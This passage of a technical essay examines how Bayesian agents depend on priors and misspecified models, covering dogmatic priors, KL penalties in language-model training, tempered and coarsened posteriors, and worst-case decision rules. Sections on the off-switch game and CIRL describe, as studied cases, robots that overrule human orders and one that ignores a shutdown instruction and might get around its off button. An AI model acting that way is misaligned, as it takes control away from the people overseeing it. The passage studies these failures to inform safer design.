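5. Deviating is worth at most 0.048, because ν, at 95.2 per cent, gives nothing and ξ can give at most 1. Following π is worth whatever ξ promises, so the agent follows π as long as that is more than 0.05.

In Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent rewarded for predicting binary digits can get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing, and an agent in a bandit problem can get stuck on any arm that gives some reward. Under a suitable universal prior, doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the best policy. These results apply to Bayesian agents in general, not just to AIXI, if the prior can be reweighted freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to sets of environments that do not contain their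 own average. A related result in statistics is that almost any sensible decision rule is the best one for some prior.

The agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it never finds out about the alternatives.

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the Turing machines behind it should count as unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a way to define a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from some reference machine. Someone must still choose the reference machine, and the rule excludes less than one might hope. With ε at 0.05, translating in one direction takes a program of at most 5 bits. The length of the program for the other direction depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the reference machine and π, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very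 short description.

An exception is environments where no mistake is permanent. There, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best policy as the agent looks further and further ahead. But a designer who wants an agent to take irreversible harm seriously has to include permanent disasters in the model class, and the agent's caution then depends on how much probability the prior gives them and which actions lead to them under that prior.

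Adding deliberate exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. With the Beta(1, 3) prior, a Thompson sampler would pull the new lever one time in eight, the probability that the lever pays more than half the time. The BayesExp algorithm goes further and approaches the best possible performance on average, whatever the universal prior. But it gives up the caution that the prior supplied because, as Leike and Hutter point out, it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

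### What a slightly wrong prior loses

Dogmatic priors are an extreme case, and most designers would worry more about a prior that is somewhat off. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured what such a prior loses. They assume that each task comes from a population with its own true prior. An agent faces one task for H rounds, the average payoffs of the actions differ by at most B, and the agent uses Thompson sampling. The gap between the two priors is their total variation distance ε, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The agent then loses at most

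2 × H² × ε × B

compared with the same agent using the true prior.

H is squared because both the chance that the agent's behaviour changes and the amount it can then lose can grow with H. In each round, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2ε on average, so over H rounds the chance that its behaviour differs at all is at most 2Hε. If it does differ, the agent can lose up to B in every round. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the bound is tight up to a constant, since for some priors the loss is about a quarter of it. With 100 rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a gap of 0.001, the worst loss is between about 5 and 20 units out of a possible 100.

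This bound covers Thompson sampling and similar methods that choose from a few random draws, but not every Bayesian rule. A rule that pulls one particular arm whenever the prior gives that arm any chance of being best can change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior. An agent that maximizes expected reward exactly can also switch actions abruptly, as the agent choosing between A and B did, but its average loss is still limited. Any fixed plan falls short of the best action by between 0 and H × B, so swapping one prior for another changes the plan's average shortfall by at most H × B × ε. The agent's plan is the best one under the wrong prior, so under the true prior the right plan can beat it by at most 2 × H × B × ε.

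In the slot machine example, the uniform and Beta(1, 3) priors are 0.385 apart and the levers' payoffs differ by at most 0.5, so the loss over two rounds is at most 0.77. The actual losses are smaller. If payout rates are uniformly distributed, an agent with the Beta(1, 3) prior loses 0.08 on average by never trying the new lever. If they follow Beta(1, 3), an agent with the uniform prior loses 0.275 on average by trying it.

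These results support a Bayesian agent that faces many modest tasks from the same population, but they are much less reassuring in two other cases. If one possible outcome is a catastrophe worth −10,000, then B is at least 10,000, and a gap of 0.001 between the priors allows an average loss of 20 in a single round. If the agent faces a situation that occurs only once, there may be no population for the prior to match. Treating the actual situation as the whole population makes the gap between it and any open-minded prior close to 1, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible loss.

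### Beliefs that make caution infinite

A designer might try to avoid the choice by using a neutral prior, one that favours no hypothesis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found that a standard prior of this kind can lead to unlimited caution. He asked how much consumption a society should give up today for one extra unit it is certain to have in the distant future. He used the power utility functions from the previous section, where γ measures curvature. Let Y be the logarithm of the ratio of future to present consumption. Apart from discounting, the answer is the average of e^(−γY), which is large when the society expects to be poor.

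If Y is normal with a known mean μ and a known SD s, this average is finite and equals e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2), a formula economists often use. Weitzman then supposed that the society has to learn s from n observations. He used the prior s^(−k), because only priors of that form lead to recommendations that don't depend on the units of measurement. After the update, the probability density of a very bad Y falls only as 1/|Y|^(n+k), much more slowly than under a normal distribution.

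The next table compares the two cases for γ = 2 and n + k = 10. Each entry is the density of an outcome multiplied by the utility of an extra unit at that outcome. The scale of each column is arbitrary, so only the trend down a column matters.

| Future consumption as a share of today's | Spread known | Spread learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 0.005% | less than 10⁻¹² | 0.05 |
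| 2 billionths | less than 10⁻⁶⁹ | 23,000 |

Worse outcomes soon stop mattering in the middle column, but in the last column they eventually matter more and more, and the total is infinite. The society should therefore give up any amount for a little more certainty. Weitzman called the general result the "dismal theorem". More data push the turning point further out, to a fall of (n + k)/γ in the logarithm, but they do not remove the problem, because for any finite n the exponential growth of e^(−γY) eventually outpaces the decay of the power law.

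To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a limit on how bad things can get. The limit works like the value of a statistical life, but for the extinction of civilization or of the natural world. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents it as a floor on consumption, labelled D for death. Weitzman wrote that the figure is presumably very large, comes from outside the model, and critically affects the conclusions. It is the same catastrophe figure that could change an agent's choice in the earlier utility example, but here the agent has no defined choice without it.

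The economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tails must be very fat, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thinks the second assumption is absurd. If a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's utility function implies that people should pay even if the probability of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

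The table supports Nordhaus on this point. With ten units of evidence, the contributions start to rise only when consumption falls below 0.7 per cent of today's. With a hundred units, they start to rise only below e^(−50) of today's consumption, which is too little for anyone to survive. A floor at 1 per cent of today's consumption would remove almost all of the problem in this example.

Nordhaus also collected output declines over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated how fast their frequency falls as they get worse. He found that an infinite result would require a γ of at least about 4, which he considers higher than the values people normally show. The estimates that Gollier and colleagues reported range from 0.1 to 100, so this is not decisive. For the very largest collapses, his figures imply a threshold nearer 3.4. His records come mostly from wars and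 commodity price shocks, whereas Weitzman was concerned with warming far beyond anything on record.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagree about where priors come from. Nordhaus objects that scientists do not start from a neutral prior, because their beliefs about how much warming follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide come mainly from physics. He uses a 400,000-year Antarctic ice core record to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C. Weitzman had already considered such a physical limit and argued that, even with one, the harm from extreme warming would be so uncertain that the loss of welfare would be unbounded for practical purposes. Weitzman (2011) later said that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities.

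Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If every action available to an agent leaves some chance of the infinitely bad outcome, then every action has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another, even if one is more cautious.

### A KL penalty as a prior

The tuning parameters from the first section can also return in Bayesian form. The clearest example is the KL penalty, which charges an agent for departing from a base policy. Developers often use it when they train a language model to please human raters. The base policy π₀ is the model before this training, r(x) is the reward for a text x, and β is the strength of the charge. The trained model π should maximize

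average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best π has the form of a Bayesian update,

π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The base policy plays the part of the prior, and e^(r(x)/β) plays the part of the likelihood. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it in more detail. Solving the formula for r gives r = β × (log π* − log π₀ + log Z). Putting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is a constant, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

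This gives a reason for the penalty. Without it, the best model would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if many other texts were nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues therefore argue that the penalty is an essential part of the training's goal.

But the update still contains β. In the database example, the operators ran the new script 1 per cent of the time, and the two scripts' estimates differed by 4. On the Bayesian reading, 1 per cent is the prior and e^(4/β) is the likelihood ratio:

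| β | Likelihood ratio | Probability of running the new script |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 1 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 97% |

Halving β squares the likelihood ratio, which is the same as counting the evidence twice. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the likelihood comes from a claim about the world, such as that a sound script passes 90 per cent of trials. The reward here comes with no such claim, so someone has to decide how much a reward difference of 4 counts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view currently offers limited guidance on settings of this kind.

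The prior is also odd because it records the operators' habits, which can differ from what anyone knows about the scripts, as the lapsed licence fee showed.

The designer doesn't need β if the requirement is a yes-or-no rule, such as never using a swear word. They can remove every text that breaks the rule and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, which is ordinary conditioning on a fact. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this as one end of a scale, where a very weak penalty amounts to treating the observation as absolute truth and a strong penalty makes for a modest update. It also notes that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping the training once the model has moved a certain KL distance from where it began, though the designer then has to choose that distance.

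### Can people or data supply the prior?

Defenders of the claim that no tuning parameter is needed have a good answer to much of this: people can check a prior in a way that they cannot check a bare penalty weight. For example, Beta(1, 3) implies a one-in-eight chance that the new lever pays more than half the time, and someone who knows slot machines can say whether that sounds right. At its best, this process is the one Nordhaus describes, in which scientists form their views from theory, measurements and expert opinion.

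People can also check a prior against outcomes. If an agent gives each script in a group a 90 per cent chance of being sound, about 90 per cent of them should turn out sound. Such forecasts are called calibrated, and an agent that acts on them will on average get the utility it expects. But this is a limited check, because *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* shows that a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always reports the overall base rate is calibrated too. Two calibrated agents can therefore treat the same script differently.

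Questioning experts works worst for rare disasters, where the probability is as hard to estimate as the size of the loss. Without a record of similar events, few experts could justify choosing a probability of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000. If the designer then tries both and keeps the one that makes the agent behave well, the probability has become a tuning parameter.

The alternative is to estimate the prior from data. Empirical Bayes does this directly, while a hierarchical model puts a further prior on the prior's mean and width and updates that as well. The company that estimated the spread of true values from several hundred tested scripts was using empirical Bayes. The same method works for the slot machine. Suppose the owner has 1,000 machines of the same type and has pulled the new lever twice on each. If it paid twice on about 100 machines, once on 300 and never on 600, the payout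 rates follow something close to Beta(1, 3). Under the uniform prior, each group would contain about 333 machines. One pull per machine would reveal the average payout rate but not how much the machines differ.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this approach works for two families of priors. Their learner spends some early tasks pulling every arm, estimates the prior from the results, and uses it in later tasks. If each arm's payout rate has its own Beta prior, the number of tasks that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of arms. If the payoffs are normally distributed and the learner must also estimate how the arms are correlated, it grows with the fourth power. In both cases, halving the error in the prior takes about four times as many tasks. In a simulation with six arms and ten rounds per task, a learner that explored for 5,000 tasks and estimated both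 the arms' averages and their correlations came close to one that knew the true prior. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off well below it. Simchowitz and colleagues tuned the length of the exploration phase and reported the best setting at each point, so the design still has a tuning parameter, though a less troublesome one than the one it replaced.

For routine choices among many similar options, data can set the width of the prior, leaving the designer little to choose. An untried action is different, partly because the learner above got its prior by pulling every arm. A cautious agent should not do that if pulling an arm could destroy the company's records.

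Second, the agent has to assume that the untried action resembles the tried ones. Suppose the operators have 400 scripts and have run only the 300 that looked safe to them. Three of those were faulty, so an agent that treats all 400 as one population puts the fault rate at about 1 per cent. It values an untried script at 13.7, above the old script's 10, and runs it. But the operators avoided the other 100 because they did not look safe, and if a fifth of them are faulty, an untried script is worth only 8. More data on the 300 would not reveal this, because the mistake is assuming that the two groups are alike. A hierarchical model could give the avoided scripts their own fault rate, but the prior on that rate would again come from the designer.

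The agent can still get evidence about an untried script without running it on live records. It can read the code, ask the operators why they avoided the script, or run it on a copy of the database. This evidence helps only to the extent that the agent's model correctly links it to what would happen on the live records.

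## How a Bayesian agent becomes overconfident when its models are wrong

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses to which the agent initially gave some probability, called its model class. If one of them is true, a condition called realizability, the evidence tends to favour it. Demski's doubts about Bayesian protection from Goodhart's law start from the fact that the usual guarantees assume realizability. If none of the hypotheses is true, the model class is misspecified. The posterior still narrows as data accumulate, so an agent whose caution comes from its uncertainty becomes less cautious even if it has come no closer to the truth.

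### Noise that the agent underestimates

Suppose an agent measures a quantity repeatedly and assumes that the noise in each measurement is normal with an SD of 1, when the SD is really 3. With a nearly flat prior, its posterior after n measurements is centred on their average with an SD of 1/√n, so its 95 per cent interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n. But the error in the average has an SD of 3/√n. The interval therefore extends only 0.65 (1.96/3) of these larger SDs on each side of the average, and it contains the true value only 49 per cent of the time.

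| Measurements | Half-width of the agent's interval | Half-width needed for 95% | How often the agent's interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 5.88 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.588 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0588 | 49% |

More data don't fix the overconfidence, because both widths shrink at the same rate. The estimate still improves, so the failure is fairly mild in the long run, but it can change decisions along the way. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game has one noisy measurement of an action's value, equal to 1. If it assumed the correct noise level, its belief would have an SD of 3, and it would defer to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. With the wrong noise level, its SD is 1, and it acts without asking.

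Shrinkage can also be too weak when the model is wrong. It cut option B's estimate from 3 to 0.6, but an agent that underestimated B's noise by a factor of three would cut it only to 2.08 and prefer B to the well-understood option A.

The fix is easy, but someone has to think of treating the SD as unknown in the agent's model. The agent can then estimate the SD from the measurements, and after twenty of them it will usually be within about half a unit of the right answer.

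### Two wrong coins

Some misspecification makes an agent sure of something false. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study an agent that considers two hypotheses about a coin, a 40 per cent chance of heads and a 60 per cent chance, and gives each a prior of one half. The coin is in fact fair, so the hypotheses are equally wrong. After x heads in n flips, the odds in favour of 40 per cent are

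(0.4/0.6)^(2x − n).

Each head multiplies the odds by two thirds and each tail by one and a half. With a fair coin, the logarithm of the odds is a random walk with no tendency to go either way. Its typical distance from zero after n tosses grows with √n, so the odds become less likely to be close to even.

| Flips | Runs in which the agent is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
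| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

After 10,000 flips, the agent is more than 95 per cent sure of one of the two hypotheses in about 94 per cent of runs. It favours each hypothesis in half of these runs.

This makes the gambler with logarithmic utility, who stakes 2p − 1 of their wealth at even odds, less cautious. At the start, the average chance of heads is 0.5, so the gambler correctly bets nothing. Once learning has made the gambler almost sure of the 60 per cent hypothesis, they stake 20 per cent of their wealth on every flip. If the next 100 flips give 50 heads and 50 tails, they are left with 13 per cent of that wealth.

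A typical run of 10,000 flips might have 5,030 heads. The odds in favour of 60 per cent are then about 37 billion to one. Yet a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time would give about 6,000 heads, with an SD of 49, so the data are almost 20 SDs from what the agent's favoured hypothesis predicts. The odds don't reflect this poor fit because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other.

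If the agent had given the fair coin a prior of one in a million, that hypothesis would typically have overtaken both rivals within about 700 flips. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero however many flips the agent sees.

Exact ties are rare, so Yang and Zhu also test a case where one hypothesis is slightly better. The coin is again fair, and the hypotheses are 42 per cent and 60 per cent. The agent eventually favours the 42 per cent hypothesis, but after 1,000 flips it is more than 99 per cent sure of the worse one in 14.8 per cent of runs. The share of such runs stays above 1 per cent from 36 flips to 11,611. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. When the agent compares 40 per cent with 42 per cent, it settles on the better one without first becoming overconfident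 in the worse one.

### Which wrong model wins

With independent observations, each one multiplies the odds of model A against model B by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and with many observations the average term settles down to

KL(truth‖B) − KL(truth‖A).

The odds grow roughly exponentially in favour of whichever model has the smaller KL divergence from the truth. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.0204 per flip for the 40 and 60 per cent hypotheses and 0.0130 for the 42 per cent one. The log odds of 42 over 60 per cent therefore rise by an average of only 0.0074 per flip, while chance moves them by about 0.36 on a single flip. It takes about 2,400 flips for the accumulated average rise to match the typical random variation.

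Kleijn and van der Vaart credit Robert Berk, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), with showing in 1966 that the posterior converges on the model with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. They had extended the idea to model classes that no finite list of parameters can describe in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). A richer class may contain a closer model, but the posterior still concentrates.

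Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2012 paper concerns the width of the posterior. When the model is right and there is enough data, a 95 per cent posterior interval contains the truth about 95 per cent of the time, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. When the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a bell curve centred on the best estimate, but generally with the wrong width. The correct variance is called the sandwich variance because its formula places the actual variability of the data between two factors that come from the model. In the noise example, the model's variance is 1/n and the sandwich variance is 9/n. Kleijn and van der Vaart use this example with a general SD to show that the intervals can contain the truth almost never or almost always.

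Hierarchical models, which use data to set the prior, have the same weakness. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that when such a model is wrong, its intervals can have the wrong coverage even with unlimited data.

The model with the smallest divergence predicts the data best on average, but it may not lead to good decisions. Suppose the database agent considers two models of a repair script, with equal priors. Each run either causes a disaster or does not, and finishes either early or late, though the timing doesn't matter. The true disaster rate is 1 in 1,000, and the true chance of finishing early is one half.

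| | Disaster rate | Chance of finishing early |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Model A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Model B | 1 in 1,000 | 60% |

Model A loses an average of 0.0059 nats of log-likelihood per run because it is wrong about disasters, and model B loses 0.0204 because it is wrong about the finishing time. After 10,000 runs, including ten disasters, the odds in favour of model A are about 10⁶³ to one, so the agent still thinks disasters are nearly impossible. If a run gains 1 unit and a disaster loses 10,000, the agent expects to gain 0.99 units per run but actually loses 9 on average.

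A designer could avoid this by letting the two rates vary separately. The models here are deliberately crude, but the same problem can arise in any model that ties rare, important events to common, unimportant ones.

### Wrong trees

Biologists have met the same problem on real data. Bayesian programs use DNA sequences to give a probability to each possible evolutionary tree, which records the order in which species split from one another. Yang and Zhu report that the first such calculation, for five great apes and 739 positions in the DNA, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Probabilities of 100 per cent are now so common that researchers tend to print only the lower ones. Yet when researchers change the model of mutation, the same data can support conflicting trees with similarly high probabilities.

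All such models simplify how DNA changes, so every tree is paired with a false model, and the pair containing the true tree is at best slightly less wrong than the others. Yang and Zhu simulated this case by generating sequences for four species from a known tree with a very short internal branch, with mutation rates that varied from site to site. They then analysed the sequences with a model that assumed the same rate at every site.

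| Sites in the sequence | True tree gets less than 1% | A wrong tree gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of datasets | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |

If the probabilities were reliable, an evolutionary tree given a probability above 99 per cent would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten times as much data made false confidence about four times as common. With enough data the analysis does settle on the true tree, but false confidence remains a risk beyond 100,000 sites.

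Another possible explanation for the overconfidence is that neighbouring sites in a gene depend on each other, so a program that treats them as independent counts the same evidence several times. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause, because it should make the overconfidence worse in coding genes than in the DNA between them, and they report the opposite.

A Bayesian can reply that the user is at fault for leaving out the true model. Yang and Zhu take this position seriously and mention a standard check, which is to simulate data from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real data. The coin agent would fail this check. But Yang and Zhu also say that an inference method should not be this sensitive to its assumptions. The obvious fix is to give some prior weight to an unresolved tree, the counterpart of the fair coin. This removes the paradox, but it means including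 a history that may be biologically implausible.

Simplifying a model too much also does more harm than simplifying it too little. *Bayesian posterior probabilities* (Morrison, 2010) re-examines simulations by Huelsenbeck and Rannala, who found that the probabilities of trees were much too high when the model left something out and slightly too low when it included too much. Morrison thinks they are slightly too high even when the model is exactly right.

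### An agent that asks only when it is unsure

An agent that consults people only when its posterior is wide will fail to ask when that posterior is unjustifiably narrow. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* with a simulated robot. In each round, a human who sometimes makes mistakes gives the robot an order, which it may follow or not. The robot assumes that the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, infers the weights from past orders, and takes the action that looks best. With a correct model, the optimal robot acts on its posterior mean and does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can overrule the human's mistakes.

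Milli and colleagues gave one robot a model with too few features. It obeyed less than it would have with the right model, and its owner could end up worse off than with blind obedience. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and its owner was still better off than with blind obedience. This asymmetry matches the one in the tree simulations.

A robot can disobey a human because its model lacks a feature the human cares about. For example, three actions might score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on speed and cleanliness. The human orders the second action because the third is noisy, but the robot has no feature for noise. No weights on speed and cleanliness make the second action best, so under the robot's model the order must be a mistake, however often the human repeats it.

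The robots in this experiment used the single most likely set of weights, not a full posterior. Milli and colleagues show that this simpler method is safer in one respect. If the robot misjudges how error-prone the human is, its estimated weights are all too large or too small by the same factor, so it still chooses the same action. A Bayesian robot weighs the human's orders against its prior, so the misjudgement can change its choice, much as the wrong noise SD changed the choice between A and B.

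*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the mistake is in the robot's formula for human reward. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.

1. A risky plan pays the human 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It therefore pays either 2 or −50. A safe plan pays 1, and shutting down pays 0.
2. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer's slip gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ.
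3. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and has the right prior for it. But it values the risky plan at 2 or 54, and both beat the alternatives. No order and no evidence about θ can change its choice, so it ignores the shutdown instruction.
4. In 5 per cent of all games, the formula is wrong and θ is 1. These games cost the human 2.5 on average, which is more than the other games can earn back.

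The robot is quite uncertain, but the same action is best under every hypothesis it considers. Carey points out that the theorems in the off-switch work don't apply here because they assume the robot's posterior is correct. An error in the prior can cause the same problem.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe plan and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This works only until the robot finds a way around the button. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a design that gives the robot no reason to remove it. *Human Control* (2023) also expresses doubt that instructions will reliably correct important errors in CIRL agents.

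Milli and colleagues proposed a test for bad models. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their experiment. It then checks how often its model, given only one order, would have chosen the action the human ordered. If that happens too rarely, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. Carey replied with the example of a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It records the human as always taking the same action, passes the test perfectly, and then takes the bad action forever, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

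### Making the data count for less

Since the posterior narrows too fast, one repair is to slow it down. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, which is usually below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

In the noise example, a power of 1/9 fully corrects the overconfidence. A normal curve with an SD of 1, raised to the power 1/9, becomes a normal curve with an SD of 3, so the intervals again contain the truth 95 per cent of the time. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews formulas that set η by matching the posterior's width to the sandwich variance, which the agent can estimate from its data. For a single quantity, these formulas all give 1/9 here, and no designer has to choose it.

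A single power can't fit several quantities. Suppose the agent estimates two and assumes a noise SD of 1 for both. This is right for one, but the other has an SD of 3. Of the three formulas for the power that Bochkina lists, one gives 1, which changes nothing. The other two give 0.56, which leaves the noisy quantity with 62 per cent coverage and the other with 99 per cent. Fully protecting the noisy quantity would take a power of 1/9 and make the agent needlessly vague about the other, so choosing a power means choosing how cautious the agent is.

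Tempering also slows the posterior without changing where it ends up. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) shows that tempered posteriors, like ordinary ones, approach a bell curve when the model is wrong. Raising the likelihood to a power leaves its peak in the same place. With the tied coins and a power of 1/9, the agent needs 81 times as many flips to become as overconfident as before. With the two models of the script, the same power cuts the odds in favour of model A from 10⁶³ to about ten million to one, which is still high enough for the agent to run the script.

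Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen published the best-known case for tempering in 2017. As Bochkina describes it, an agent has 100 data points and 40 candidate predictors, of which four matter. It assumes the noise is equally strong everywhere, but the noise varies from point to point. Its model class contains the right coefficients, yet ordinary Bayesian inference fails to settle on them. An average of several bad models can predict the data better than the best single model, so the data don't move the posterior away from the bad ones. Bochkina traces part of the failure to the prior, which was far from weak in that set-up, so the likelihood may not be the only cause.

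Grünwald and van Ommen's condition for a safe power compares every model in the class with the best one. The average of

(probability of an observation under the model / its probability under the best model)^η

must be at most 1, where the average is over the true distribution. In the noise example this again gives a power of at most 1/9. For a fair coin and the hypotheses 42 and 60 per cent, the limit is about 0.11. Under such a power, the expected odds in favour of the worse hypothesis never exceed their starting value of 1, so at any given sample size the chance that they reach 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99. At 1,000 flips it is in fact about 1 in 100,000, compared with 14.8 per cent for ordinary Bayes. In exchange, the agent typically needs about 5,600 flips instead of 620 to become 99 per cent sure of the better hypothesis. For the tied coins, no power above zero meets the condition.

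Computing that limit requires the truth, so Grünwald devised a method called SafeBayes that estimates a power from the data:

1. Pick a candidate power and go through the observations in order.
2. Before each observation, form the tempered posterior from the earlier ones and draw a single model from it at random.
3. Score that model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation, averaged over the possible draws.
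4. Repeat this for other powers and keep the one with the best total score.

Drawing one model at a time prevents a group of bad models from looking good just because their average predicts well. Nobody has to choose η by hand, but someone still has to supply the list of candidate values.

SafeBayes chooses the power η to give good predictions, not intervals with accurate coverage. In the noise example with a nearly flat prior, the expected loss on the next measurement after m measurements is, up to a constant, ½(9 + 9/m + 1/(ηm)). This loss falls as η rises, because the posterior narrows and draws from it land closer to the average. SafeBayes would therefore choose the largest power on its list. If that is 1, coverage stays at 49 per cent. Bochkina bases the choice of method on the purpose of the inference.

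Bochkina says that putting a prior on η and learning it with Bayes' rule doesn't work, because η describes the failure of the model. In the coin example, every sequence of flips has a probability below 1, and raising that probability to a smaller power η always brings it closer to 1. The data would therefore always favour η = 0, at which the agent ignores them.

### Putting a limit on the evidence

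Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior treats the model as only approximately right. Instead of conditioning on the exact data, the agent conditions on the model having produced something close to them. In the usual version, this is roughly the same as using the power

α / (α + n),

where n is the number of observations. However many there are, they never count for more than about α. The user sets α, which expresses how far the data may stray from the model, and a smaller value allows a larger gap.

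This works for the tied coins. With α at 100, after 10,000 flips the agent typically gives each hypothesis between 40 and 60 per cent, and in such runs the gambler stakes at most 4 per cent. The drawback is that an agent with a good model also never becomes more confident than about 100 observations would make it.

Applied to the script models after 10,000 runs, with a gain of 1 per run and a loss of 10,000 per disaster, it gives:

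| α | Effective power | Probability of model B, which has the right disaster rate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 19% | stop using the script |
| 300 | 0.029 | 1.4% | keep using it |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | about 1 in 500,000 | keep using it |

The choice changes when α is about 155. A person who understands the model may have some idea how far to trust it, but probably not that precisely. In this example, α has the same role as λ in an impact penalty.

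### Neural networks that did better with a power above 1

Tempering for the sake of caution assumes that the data should count for less. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported the opposite for neural networks. Their networks often predicted better on test data when the posterior was "cold", meaning raised to a power above 1 and so narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. (They raised the prior to the same power as the likelihood.)

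Laurence Aitchison offered an explanation in which the narrower posterior is correct. Makers of image datasets often keep only images on which several labellers agree. If three labellers each choose a label with probability p, the chance that all three choose it is p³, so the right likelihood is the cube of the usual one. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used enormous computing power to sample posteriors accurately, and found that the effect largely disappeared without data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of each image. On both accounts, the networks' likelihood misdescribed how the data were produced, and the power compensated for the error.

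A designer who wants a cautious agent but picks the power by test accuracy may get one that is more confident than an ordinary Bayesian agent. Accuracy on typical images is little guide to how wide the posterior should be for an input unlike any in the training set. The same applies to agents that use an ensemble of separately trained networks in place of a posterior, where the equivalent of the power is implicit in the training settings.

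### Who sets the number

With some of these repairs, the data determine the number. An agent can learn a noise SD, match its posterior to the sandwich variance, or run SafeBayes. Temperature scaling, which *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* recommends for a miscalibrated predictor, fits its correction on held-out examples. These methods may be enough for a company with thousands of similar scripts and quick feedback, and they weaken the objection that a misspecified Bayesian agent must go back to a hand-picked λ.

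These repairs work by detecting a mismatch between the model and the observations. They cannot detect one that concerns an action nobody has tried or a disaster too rare to affect the score, and we can only assume that a power that suits the logged data also suits those cases. The repairs that could help there require the designer to choose a number again, either α in the coarsened posterior or the length and pass mark of an initial period of obedience. The designer can also widen the model class. Adding the fair coin, for example, takes hardly any prior probability, but someone has to think of it.

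## Averaging against worst-case rules

A designer who distrusts an agent's posterior can keep it but change the agent's decision rule. The agent still updates by Bayes' rule, but it plans for the worst of its hypotheses instead of averaging over them, or refuses any action that would be dangerous under at least one plausible hypothesis. These rules are explicitly pessimistic, and researchers disagree about whether they add anything that a better prior or utility function could not.

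### Armstrong and Demski on mixtures of utility functions

Armstrong had defended expected utility against Goodhart's law. His *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* compares an agent that maximizes the average of its candidate utility functions with one that maximizes the lowest of them. In a case with two candidates, plan A scores 1,000,000 under the first and 0.999 under the second, while plan B scores 1 under both. The agent that maximizes the minimum picks B, giving up 999,999 units under the first candidate to gain 0.001 under the second. The averaging agent picks A unless it thinks the second candidate is about a billion times likelier than the first.

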